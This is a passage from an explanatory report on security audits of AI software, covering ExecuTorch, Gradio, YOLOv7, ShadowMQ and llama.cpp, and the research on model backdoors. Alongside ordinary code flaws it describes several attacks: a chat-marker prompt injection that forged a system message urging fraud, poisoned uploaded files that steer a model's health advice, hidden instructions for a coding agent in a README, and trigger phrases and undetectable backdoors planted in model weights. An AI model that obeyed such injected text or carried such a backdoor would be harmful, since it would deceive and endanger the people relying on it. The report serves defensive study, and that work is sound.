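The first line inserts a folder's name into the command. The second passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, because `shell=True` is set. A semicolon separates commands in a shell, so if the folder is named `photos; poweroff;`, the shell runs git and then tries to switch off the machine. This is a *command injection*. The usual fix is to pass a list, `["git", "-C", path, "describe", "--tags"]`, and leave out `shell=True`. Python then starts git directly, and git receives the whole name as one argument.

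Crighton and colleagues listed seven calls of this kind in three files. A short rule for Semgrep, an open-source static analysis tool, would find them all:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: python-shell-true
    pattern: subprocess.check_output(..., shell=True, ...)
    message: A shell will interpret this text. Pass a list instead.
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
```

The three dots stand for any other arguments. Semgrep compares the pattern with the structure of the code, so line breaks and spacing make no difference. The rule would still miss `shell=1`, which has the same effect in Python. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* describes this problem in a rule for the numerical library NumPy, where any positive number enables loading pickle files, so the firm's rule matches numbers as well as `True`.

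A pattern rule also flags calls that no attacker can influence. *Data-flow analysis* (also called taint analysis) leaves these out by tracing where the text in a call came from. Someone first specifies which functions return untrusted data (the *sources*) and which calls are dangerous (the *sinks*). The tool marks every value that comes from a source and keeps the mark when the program assigns the value to a variable, joins it to other text or passes it to another function. It removes the mark when the value goes through a *sanitiser*, which is code known to make it safe. If a marked value reaches a sink, the tool raises an alert and lists the steps from source to sink.

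Four of the YOLOv7 calls show the difference.

| Command that the shell receives | Who can influence the text | Pattern rule | Data-flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git fetch && git config --get remote.origin.url` | Nobody, the text is fixed | Alert | No alert |
| `git rev-parse --abbrev-ref HEAD` | Nobody, the text is fixed | Alert | No alert |
| `git rev-list {branch}..origin/master --count` | Whoever named the branch | Alert | Alert, if branch names count as a source |
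| `git -C {path} describe --tags --long --always` | Whoever named the folder | Alert | Alert, if folder names count as a source |

The last column depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the rule. If that person did not consider that a stranger might choose a branch name, the tool does not flag the third call, which is one of the real faults.

Ready-made rules found few faults in the ExecuTorch audit. Standard and in-house Semgrep rules found only one, which the auditors had already reported. Another tool, Cppcheck, found nothing relevant in ExecuTorch's own code, and GitHub's CodeQL found one fault. The auditors then wrote five Semgrep rules based on mistakes they had already seen in the code, and these found 26 more instances. The project can keep running such rules after the auditors leave.

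### Why these tools raise false positives

Static analysis tools often report faults that do not exist, and someone has to check each report. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) studied the causes of these false alerts in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*. They ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of 110 Java projects and selected the ten queries that raised the most false alerts. Those queries produced 19,456 false alerts, more than half from a single query about user input reaching log files.

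The researchers then examined 500 reported paths and code locations by hand, 50 from each query, and sorted them by main cause:

- In 36.6 percent, CodeQL had missed a check or a constraint in the code. For example, a program may confirm that a file lies inside a permitted folder before opening it, using a function that CodeQL does not recognise as a safeguard.
- In 29.4 percent, the code ran only in a harmless setting, such as a test.
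- In 27.6 percent, CodeQL had treated trusted data as untrusted, for instance a value that only an administrator can set.
- The remaining 6.4 percent came from errors in how CodeQL models parallel processes and dangerous calls.

Most of these causes involve local knowledge that a general query lacks. Sajadi and colleagues added some of that knowledge to the queries, which removed 81.8 percent of the false positives they had reviewed. However, the same changes removed only 15.8 percent of everything the ten queries had reported, and they also suppressed one of the eight true positives. A company should therefore expect to tune such a tool to its own code. For the staff assistant, that could mean specifying which function checks an employee's right to open a document.

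The study is a limited guide to AI software. It covers Java, whereas most AI software is in Python and C++, and it deliberately used the noisiest queries. The initial count also treated an alert as false unless it involved the project's known vulnerability, so some of the 19,456 alerts may be real faults that nobody has catalogued.

### A tensor that needs no memory

A model file specifies the dimensions of each tensor, and the program that loads the file uses them to calculate how much memory to reserve. A tensor of 65,536 by 65,536 four-byte elements needs 16 gibibytes, but the following illustrative code reserves no memory for it.

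```c
uint32_t count = rows * cols;      // 65,536 x 65,536 becomes 0
float *data = malloc(count * 4);   // asks for 0 bytes
float *p = data;
for (uint32_t r = 0; r < rows; r++)
    for (uint32_t c = 0; c < cols; c++)
        *p++ = fill_value;         // writes anyway
```

An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. The true product is one more than that, so the result returns to 0, as an old car's odometer does after its last number. This error is called an *integer overflow*. The program then reserves zero bytes, but the two loops use the rows and columns separately, so they still run and write past the reserved memory. The program will probably crash. An attacker who controls the values and knows what lies next in memory may be able to overwrite an address that the program later jumps to, and so run their own code.

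The missing check belongs before the multiplication:

```c
if (cols != 0 && rows > UINT32_MAX / cols)
    return ERROR_TOO_LARGE;
```

Division cannot overflow here. The largest value divided by 65,536 is 65,535, rounded down, so the program rejects a file with 65,536 rows. The multiplication by four needs its own check, because a tensor of 32,768 by 32,768 elements passes the test above, but its size in bytes is again 4,294,967,296, which becomes 0.

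ExecuTorch contained both kinds of error. It multiplied dimensions without checking for overflow, and on a 32-bit device the element count has only 32 bits. On 64-bit machines, Cygan and colleagues used a larger tensor, of 2,097,152 by 2,097,152 by 1,048,576 elements. A 64-bit integer can hold the element count, 2<sup>62</sup>, but at four bytes each the elements take up 2<sup>64</sup> bytes, which wraps to 0. ExecuTorch checked whether the tensor fitted into its 64-byte buffer, but the tensor passed because its calculated size was 0.

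One of the CodeQL queries the auditors published skips arithmetic on 64-bit numbers because overflow is much less likely there. This reduces false positives, but the query would have missed the 64-bit error.

### How fuzzing would reach it

To fuzz a model loader, an auditor writes a *harness*, a small program that tries to load and run any sequence of bytes as a model file. The fuzzer supplies the bytes. It typically starts from a few valid files, changes them at random and records which parts of the code each version triggers. It keeps any version that reaches new code and changes it further. Over many rounds, this produces files that pass the early checks and reach code deeper in the program.

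Random changes would waste much of this effort. ExecuTorch's files carry a short marker such as "ET12" near the start, and four random bytes would match a given marker about once in four billion tries. Auditors therefore give the fuzzer a dictionary of useful fragments. Cygan and colleagues' dictionary contained format markers, common numbers and the names of operations. They used a language model to draft it and the first version of the harness.

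To trigger the overflow in the example above, the fuzzer could start from a valid file containing a one-by-one tensor. Many formats store the number 1 as the bytes 01 00 00 00 and 65,536 as 00 00 01 00, so the fuzzer only needs to change a few bytes or use a single dictionary entry twice. The count does not have to wrap to exactly zero. With 65,537 rows and columns, it wraps to 131,073, which is still far too small.

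A program can write just outside the memory it has reserved and keep running without any visible error. Auditors therefore compile it with AddressSanitizer, which places forbidden zones around each reserved block. If the program writes into one of these zones, the tool stops it and reports the line responsible.

Fuzzing contributed to 23 of the 42 ExecuTorch findings, although the project already had fuzz tests. Neither of the size errors described above is among those 23. A custom Semgrep rule flagged the unchecked size calculations, which is a good reason to use both methods.

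### From a crash to a rated finding

A crash or an alert does not establish a vulnerability until someone shows that an attacker could cause it. The harness may be faulty, or a check elsewhere may stop the dangerous data from arriving. Cygan and colleagues traced the cause of each fuzzer crash and reproduced the crash on a clean copy of ExecuTorch. For the 64-bit size error, they built a model file that filled the oversized tensor with a chosen value. ExecuTorch's standard program for running models loaded the file, overwrote neighbouring memory and crashed. They demonstrated memory corruption but not a full takeover, which they described as a possible next step.

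Trail of Bits rates each finding by *severity*, the damage the fault could cause, and *difficulty*, how hard it would be to exploit. A high-severity fault could affect many users and have serious legal, financial or reputational consequences. Difficulty is low if public tools exist for the attack or someone could script it, medium if the attacker must write an exploit or know the system in depth, and high if the attack requires privileged access, complex technical knowledge or a second weakness.

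Auditors can rate the same mistake differently depending on where it occurs in the code. Several ExecuTorch components checked that a piece of data lay within a file by adding its starting position to its length and comparing the sum with the file's size. If the starting position is large enough, the sum wraps round to a small number and passes the check. The auditors rated this high in severity and medium in difficulty in the components that read files from disk, but low in severity and high in difficulty in one that reads a model already in memory. They rated the difficulty high because they assumed that devices using this component usually have the model built into their firmware or fetch it from trusted storage, so an attacker can rarely supply a malicious file.

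Severity ratings also depend on the scale used. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an overflow during ExecuTorch model loading that causes too little memory to be reserved and may allow code execution. It is scored 5.9 out of 10 (medium), whereas Cygan and colleagues rated the 64-bit size error they reported as high. Clients should read each report's severity definitions before comparing the number of high-severity findings.

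### Report, fix and re-check

For each finding, the report gives its location in the code, explains the fault, describes how an attacker could use it and recommends a repair. Trail of Bits usually adds a longer-term recommendation for preventing the whole class of error. For ExecuTorch, its longer-term recommendations included checking all data as soon as the program reads it and considering a memory-safe programming language for the next generation.

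The developers write the fixes, since they know what else a change might break. The auditors then examine each fix, but not the whole program again. Cygan and colleagues examined the fixes over three days in April 2026 and judged 37 of the 42 findings resolved, three partly resolved and two unresolved.

The five remaining cases show why a re-check is worth paying for. One fix rejected negative memory sizes but set no upper limit, so a malicious file could still exhaust the device's memory. A high-severity fault involved an outdated way of storing constants. The team disabled the feature in the open-source version but left it on in internal builds, with plans to phase it out. The team declined to fix an endless loop because the cause lay in another project's library. It had also not agreed on a limit for tensor dimensions to prevent very large memory requests. A user who read only the number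 of resolved findings would not know to guard against these remaining problems.

### Three audits and their limits

Trail of Bits carried out all three audits, so they show one firm's practice. Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) gives the counts for Gradio.

| | ExecuTorch | Gradio 5 | YOLOv7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the audit | 2026 | 2024 | 2023 |
| Effort | 9 engineer-weeks | 4 engineer-weeks | 4 engineer-weeks, half on the threat model |
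| Main focus | Model loading and memory safety | Web server and sharing service | Handling of outside data |
| Findings | 42 | 27 | 12 |
| High severity | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Medium | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 19 | 11 | 4 |
| Informational or undetermined | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The totals are not a ranking of the projects by safety, because the auditors had different amounts of time, code and prior suspicion. YOLOv7 had the fewest findings but arguably the harshest verdict, as Crighton and colleagues judged it unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles. They expected further faults because the code had no automated tests apart from the usual evaluation of the model. They reported that they did not compare the model code with the academic papers it was based on and gave little attention to the logging and plotting functions. The audit is now mainly of historical interest, but command injection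 and unsafe model files remain good reasons to read research code before using it in a product.

The Gradio audit had a wider scope. Trail of Bits' *Application security assessment* (2024) lists four settings: apps on a developer's own machine, apps on Hugging Face's servers, the built-in links for sharing an app, and the automated pipeline that builds and tests the software. According to *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), six of the high-severity findings concerned the web server and two the sharing service. An audit limited to the code that developers install would have missed the worst flaw, a configuration error that exposed the control interface of Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, at a public web address. The auditors used it to gain full control of a Gradio server. An attacker could have redirected every shared app's traffic through their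 own machine and recorded uploaded files and chats.

Hugging Face fixed the reported issues before releasing Gradio 5 in October 2024. The team also deleted old code, encrypted the sharing connection and added Semgrep and CodeQL to its automatic checks. Even so, Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* cautions that nobody can prove that there are no vulnerabilities.

For ExecuTorch, the auditors were blunter and wrote that they were "convinced that additional high-severity issues remain undiscovered". They had concentrated on the C++ code that loads and runs models, and left these parts wholly or partly unexamined:

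- The Python code that exports and compiles models was not a main focus.
- They examined four of the *backends*, the components that hand work to particular chips or libraries. They did not review others in depth, including those for Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek hardware.
- They searched the mathematical operations for known error patterns but did not check each one fully.
- They did not review the code that connects ExecuTorch to Android and iOS.

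OSTIF, which commissioned the audit, therefore recommended a complete review of the components. The auditors also advised developers not to load models from untrusted sources until ExecuTorch's checks improved significantly. The project has since added a step that validates a model file when the program loads it.

An audit also covers only one version of the code. In February 2026, the security company Tenable (2026) reported a high-severity vulnerability in Gradio. Some apps running outside Hugging Face's servers had a login page that put the app owner's access token into the visitor's cookie, in a form that was easy to decode. Anyone who could reach such an app could steal the token. Fixing the problem required upgrading to version 6.6.0, which came out more than a year after the audited release.

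## What do audits of AI software find?

An audit of a single project, such as ExecuTorch or Gradio, shows what one team found in one codebase. To learn what is typical, researchers have reviewed many projects at once or collected vulnerabilities reported by others. Most of what they found were ordinary software flaws, such as missing permission checks, unsafe loading of data and memory errors. Vulnerabilities that depend on a model's behaviour are a small minority in most counts, though the share depends on how researchers define them and how thoroughly they search.

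### Four hours on each of 25 projects

In late 2024, Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, paid for a review of 25 AI projects, with support from OSTIF. Korczynski and Korczynski of the security firm Ada Logics chose the projects for their popularity, activity and relevance. The sample included training tools, programs for running models, chat applications and agents, among them Ollama, LangChain and AutoGPT. The reviewers did not arrange the work with the maintainers beforehand and reported their findings privately.

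They first looked at how each project develops its software.

| Practice | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Ran no security static analysis | 19 |
| Ran it on every change | 1 |
| Had fuzz tests, but did not run them continuously | 2 |
| Had dependencies (outside packages) with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| Had 100 or more such dependencies | 5 |
| Used a tool that updates dependencies automatically | 11 |
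| Had no security policy telling people how to report a vulnerability | 16 |
| Consistently reviewed all changes | 0 |

Some of these figures about projects' habits look worse than they are. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code that users would probably not run in production. The standard for reviewing changes was also strict, since it required approval from two maintainers who had not worked on the change. But many projects accepted changes that nobody had reviewed.

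Thirteen of the projects had published CVEs in the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski found no sign of earlier security work in the other twelve, so the lack of published CVEs for those projects may mean only that nobody had looked for vulnerabilities.

The reviewers then read code by hand for four hours per project, or 100 hours in total. This was a search for obvious problems, whereas Trail of Bits spent nine engineer-weeks on ExecuTorch alone. The reviewers concentrated on critical vulnerabilities, both traditional ones and those on a list of ten risks for language-model applications from the nonprofit OWASP. They found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities, including one that they could demonstrate but not trace to any line of code.

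Several of the ten were prompt injections with an ordinary programming mistake behind them. Chat applications usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages contain the developer's instructions and have more authority than user messages. Before the model runs, the application joins the messages into one long text, with markers that show where each message begins and ends and what role it has. One application pasted the user's words between two markers without checking whether the words contained markers too. An attacker could then write a single message made up of:

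1. a greeting, followed by the marker that closes a user message;
2. the marker that opens a system message, an instruction to talk the victim into sending money, and the marker that closes it;
3. the marker that opens a new user message, and another greeting.

The application added its own closing marker at the end, so the whole text was well formed. The model received the middle part as a system message, as if the developer had written it.

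This is the same mistake as the command injection in YOLOv7, where a semicolon in a folder name ended one command and began another. It can be fixed in a similar way, by removing or neutralising the markers in anything a user types. The attacker can still write the instruction as a user message, and the model may still follow it, but it no longer has the developer's authority.

Two other findings concerned applications that downloaded data for training or prompts without checking that it was the data they expected. Anyone who took over the server could replace the data. Package managers have long used checksums and signatures to guard against this, but the reviewers found no such checks in any of the 25 projects.

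Fuzzing found more bugs than reading the code did. Korczynski and Korczynski added fuzzing to one project written in a memory-unsafe language and connected the project to OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Fuzzing has since found nearly 50 bugs in the project, at least ten of them relevant to security.

### What a scanner counts

Static analysis can cover far more code than two people can read. In *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues ran Bandit, a static analysis tool, on 36,022 Python scripts from 278 open-source projects that used supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They discarded alerts they judged false and matched the rest to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of fault, which left 3,964 weaknesses of 22 types. Between 9 and 16 percent of scripts had at least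 one, depending on which of three collections they came from.

A third of the weaknesses (1,328) were uses of potentially dangerous functions, such as those that load pickle files. The next most common were possible command injection (551) and weak random-number generators (509).

The total overstates the number of vulnerabilities. Bhuiyan and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every dangerous function without checking whether the program misused it, and counted each hard-coded password under two types. Their examples raise further doubts. The example of a hard-coded password is a variable named "token" that holds a language program's placeholder for unknown words. The example of weak random numbers is code that picks a colour, which an attacker would have no reason to guess. The command injection type also includes alerts about commands started without a shell, although avoiding the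 shell is the usual fix.

The results are more useful as a guide to where an auditor should look. This kind of code often uses pickle and shell commands, and somebody needs to check where the data comes from each time.

### Web faults in applications, memory errors in inference software

Security advisories, in which projects announce vulnerabilities, avoid much of this noise because somebody has usually confirmed the problem. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu collected the GitHub advisories of 89 popular applications built around language models and of three inference frameworks, which such applications use to run models. They found 50 up to June 2025, 21 for the applications and 29 for the frameworks.

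Most of the flaws in the applications were ones also common in ordinary websites. Six advisories described server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. If the staff assistant could open web links, for example, someone might use it to read a page visible only inside the company's network. Five described stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves text containing a script that later runs in another user's browser. Most of the others involved missing or weak permission checks.

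Ten advisories for the inference frameworks described ways to crash or overload the server, and seven described ways to run code on it. Where these advisories gave a cause, it was nearly always a memory error or unsafe deserialisation. Unsafe deserialisation turns received bytes back into program objects without ruling out harmful ones, as Python's pickle module does. None of the application advisories gave either cause. An auditor would therefore test the assistant's application code much like a website, and would fuzz its inference server.

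Fifteen of the 29 framework advisories had no CWE type, and some of these faults are specific to serving language models. For example, servers often save their processing of the start of a prompt to answer faster when another prompt starts the same way. A user who times the replies may therefore be able to tell whether someone else has sent a particular text. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of sharing in their principle of least common mechanism, but a scanner for coding errors would not flag it.

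The median time from a flaw's first affected release to the fixed one was 41 days for applications and about 399 days for inference frameworks. These figures measure how long users were exposed, not how quickly maintainers responded to a report. They may be too high, because Gomez-Rangel and colleagues assumed that a flaw dated from a project's first release if the advisory gave no starting version.

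The sample is small and uneven. One inference server, vLLM, accounts for 18 of the 50 advisories, and all 21 application advisories came from ten of the 89 applications. The other 79 had published none, but this is weak evidence that they were secure, as it is for the twelve projects without CVEs.

### ShadowMQ, a flaw that spread by copying

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its models, received data with a function called `recv_pyobj()`. The function belongs to a Python library for ZeroMQ, which programs use to send each other messages. Inference software needs such messages because a large model often runs as several processes or on several machines.

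`recv_pyobj()` uses pickle to load whatever it receives, so it runs any function call that the message contains. Llama Stack used it on a network socket that did not require a login, so anyone who could connect could run code on the server by sending one message. A malicious model file exploits the same weakness in pickle, but the attacker first has to get somebody to load the file.

Oligo then found nearly identical code in several other inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both. Oligo first found the flaw in Llama Stack, but the copying it documents started from vLLM, so Llama Stack may not have been the source.

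| Project | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack (CVE-2024-50050) | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format | Messages can no longer contain function calls |
| vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) | Made a newer engine the default | The old engine kept the flaw |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | Added a check (HMAC) that the sender holds a secret key | Strangers' messages fail the check |
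| Modular's Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | Messages can no longer contain function calls |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | Still vulnerable when Oligo published |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | Still vulnerable when Oligo published |

Replacing pickle is the most thorough of these repairs. A key check blocks outsiders only as long as the key stays secret. Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but Gomez-Rangel and colleagues list it as unpatched, because the maintainer considered a patch unnecessary for a retired engine and an uncommon setup. Whether the flaw affects a company depends on which vLLM engine it runs.

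The same class of vulnerability keeps appearing in this kind of software. In September 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) listed a critical case of unsafe deserialisation in LightLLM, another inference server. Another case followed in October in LMCache, which stores a model's intermediate results for reuse. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), attackers could exploit the flaw without logging in if other machines could reach LMCache's server, and no fix existed at the time. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6, which suggests that 0.5.6 contains the fix.

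It is hard to say how many companies are exposed to ShadowMQ, because the thousands of ZeroMQ sockets Oligo found on the public internet could also belong to unrelated programs. There is a better figure for known vulnerabilities in general. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 63,243 publicly reachable language-model services and found that 45.6 percent had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. A few popular programs, including Ollama and Open WebUI, accounted for more than 90 percent of the affected services.

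### Ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp

llama.cpp is a program for running language models on one's own hardware. Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller products contain it, so they can inherit its flaws without anyone copying code by hand. In August 2026, Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, described ten vulnerabilities that they had found in it for the security company Cyera.

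llama.cpp is written in C and C++, and its programmers have to reserve and release memory themselves. Tokarev and Itach looked for places where outside data or code in a safer language reaches this layer. They chose the Android interface, the web server and the part that reads model files. For each, they worked out what happens when the program does one thing at a time, then asked what could go wrong if two steps overlapped.

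The two server flaws they describe are *use-after-free* errors, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. The web server has an option to unload the model after a set number of idle seconds. The error happens like this:

1. A request arrives, and the part of the program that handles it checks that the model is loaded.
2. The handler starts reading the request, which takes a while if the text is long.
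3. Another part of the program decides that the server is idle, unloads the model and releases its memory.
4. The handler looks up the request's words in the model's vocabulary, which is no longer there.

An attacker can meanwhile send requests of the right size, hoping that their contents land in the released memory. Tokarev and Itach succeeded about once in 100 attempts and made the server read from an address they had chosen. They did not take over the server, which would have required further steps. In the Android interface, they used a similar error to run code of their choice inside an app.

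Both server flaws score 9.2 out of 10 on the current version of the severity scale, but only servers with the idle option switched on are vulnerable to the attack.

When Tokarev and Itach last checked on 1 June 2026, five of the ten vulnerabilities were still unpatched, including both server flaws. They published their own patches for these five. The Android flaw was partly fixed. The project had replaced the old code, but the new code still lacked some protection against overlapping steps.

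The researchers say disclosure went badly. They sent their first report in July 2025, and the project closed several of their reports without a fix. MITRE, which assigns many CVE numbers, never gave them any, so they turned to VulnCheck, which assigned them in May 2026. The idle option behind the two server flaws was added five months after the first report.

Further vulnerability reports have followed, two of them about the component that lets llama.cpp spread a model over several machines. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) records a vulnerability from August whose GitHub issue closed automatically because nobody had responded. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes one from November, rated 9.3 for severity, that lets an attacker without a login write to the server's memory. Build b12658 fixes it. A company using a product built on llama.cpp would have to find out which build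 the product contains.

### The software, or what auditors look for?

Larger collections of vulnerabilities show the same pattern. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers worked out by hand how each attack proceeds. Only 41 of the vulnerabilities, or 1.4 percent, required a language model to take part in the attack. In one of these, an attacker gets LanceDocChatAgent, an agent in the Langroid framework, to write a malicious expression, which the program then runs as code.

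Wang and colleagues found a much higher share, classing 98 of 529 vulnerabilities (18.5 percent) as specific to language models. Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. More than half of the 98 concern the handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets, and the most common of these problems is unsafe model loading. Ma and colleagues count that as conventional because the attack succeeds before the model generates any output. Only 24 of the 529 vulnerabilities (4.5 percent) came from a failure to check what a model had generated.

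Labels can also hide a model's part in an attack. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 GitHub advisories and found no new type of coding fault. It then reclassified a random 100 using OWASP's list. Prompt injection applied to 18, and excessive agency (giving a model more freedom or permissions than is safe) applied to 20. If an attacker's prompt leads a model to call a tool that passes the model's text to a shell, the advisory would be labelled "command injection", which is correct but describes only the last step.

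Search methods affect the results more directly. Bandit reports only what its rules describe. Wang and colleagues took 348 of their 529 vulnerabilities from one website that pays for reports, so their sample partly reflects what that site pays for. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), most of the documented flaws found by AI systems are memory-safety flaws, and AI developers concentrate their searches on these.

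The 25-project review gives the clearest hint that AI-specific vulnerabilities go unreported. In the previous two years, those projects had disclosed only one vulnerability that fitted OWASP's AI list. Two reviewers who used the list to search the projects found ten in 100 hours. Audits designed for agents find other kinds of problems. In one case in *AgentLens* (2026), an attacker hid instructions for a coding agent in the comments of a README file, the introductory document of a software project.

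Attention alone cannot explain which flaws appear in the advisories. Academic researchers have concentrated on attacks through the model's input. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security and found that 66 percent dealt with prompt injection and related attacks, while 4.7 percent dealt with tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. If people simply found what they looked for, prompt injection should dominate the advisories too.

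One likely reason is that an advisory names a product, the affected versions and usually a release that fixes the problem. A memory error fits this form well, but a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources often does not, because no new release will fix it and a maintainer may not regard it as a fault in the product.

The ordinary vulnerabilities are therefore real and numerous, and the coding habits behind them are easy to see in most of the 25 projects. The figures of 1.4 and 4.5 percent are better read as minimums for what attackers can do through a model, and they don't measure damage. Ma and colleagues found that 21 of their 41 cases were critical, a larger share than among the conventional vulnerabilities in their comparison. In 20 of the 41, the program ran code or expressions that the model had written.

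## What can a source-code audit not see?

One of the ten AI-specific vulnerabilities that Korczynski and Korczynski found in their review of 25 projects had no location in the code. It was in an application that lets people ask a language model about documents and images they upload. An analyst might well use it on PDF files from strangers. By controlling one file, the reviewers got the model to give harmful health advice, leave out other files, and make recommendations that contradicted those files. They found the problem by thinking about who might write the files rather than by reading the code.

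The closest thing to a cause is that the application did nothing to protect users from harmful files. Korczynski and Korczynski add that no available mechanism prevents such attacks when only some of the files are harmful. A different architecture, such as the map-reduce pattern, could still have limited the damage.

The case fits a more general argument about source-code audits:

1. What an AI system does depends on its code, its data and its model's weights.
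2. A source-code audit examines the code.
3. So the code can be correct while an attacker controls what the model does.

### The same code with different weights

A very small model is enough to show the first step. Suppose a company uses this function to approve expense claims:

```python
def approve(features, weights):
    score = sum(f * w for f, w in zip(features, weights))
    return score > 0
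```

Each feature is 1 if it applies to the claim and 0 if it does not. Two sets of weights could go with this code.

| Feature | Honest weights | Backdoored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to every claim | 1 | 1 |
| Receipt missing | −2 | −2 |
| Amount over the limit | −2 | −2 |
| Text contains "Lisbon annex" | 0 | 5 |

A claim over the limit, with no receipt, that mentions the Lisbon annex scores −3 and fails with the honest weights, but scores 2 and passes with the backdoored ones. Claims without the phrase get the same result with either set of weights. The code contains no fault for an auditor to find, and the training code may be sound too. If somebody had slipped enough old, approved claims containing the phrase into the training data, correct training code could have learned the weight of 5.

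It is easy to find a particular value in a table of four numbers, but a language model has billions of weights that act together, and usually no single weight corresponds to a phrase. Booth and colleagues warn that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly.

The second step is easier to challenge, because an auditor doesn't have to stop at the code. A company that has downloaded a model also has its weights and could have someone examine them. Cryptographers have studied how much this could reveal.

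### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one.

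The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier. The attacker adds a routine that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes the output if it is. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a tester who only submits inputs has no practical chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof covers only this kind of testing, and it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. They did not try to hide the routine from someone who examines the model, so a careful reader might notice it.

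The second construction holds even against an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It covers two types of network with a single hidden layer. A network of the first type computes the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, the program draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random before training, and training sets the wᵢ. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random draw. The tampered gᵢ look random, but the product of each with the secret key is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to the input therefore moves every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the decision. Telling the tampered numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, and on which they base encryption meant to withstand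 quantum computers.

An auditor could find this tampering in the code that drew the numbers, but a dishonest trainer would not hand that code over. The finished classifier has no branch that checks for a trigger, so an auditor reading its code would find no suspicious line. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models.

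These undetectability results are limited to classifiers, and the stronger one covers only simple networks, which are very different from the language model in the staff assistant. In the stronger construction, anyone who sees an altered input beside the original can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the key's holder against the lattice-based version. That backdoor therefore gives its owner little advantage over an ordinary search for misleading inputs.

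Later work has extended the theory towards models that people use. Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training, with some restrictions on the other layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, under a different assumption about what is hard to compute. The attack succeeded more than 93 percent of the time on one standard set of images. It lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 points, which a buyer who knew the original model's score might notice.

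A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits) and gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute 512 + 139, the user picks a random number, such as 700, and asks the program for 512 + 700, which is 212, and 139 − 700, which is 439. The user then asks for 212 + 439 and gets 651. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer removes most errors. The user never submits the original sum, so a wrong answer planted there does no harm.

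The proofs apply to tasks whose correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones. Summarising a CV is not such a task, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence for real-world models.

### How few poisoned documents are enough?

The loan firm controls the whole training process, while an attacker who can only put text on the web has much less control. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

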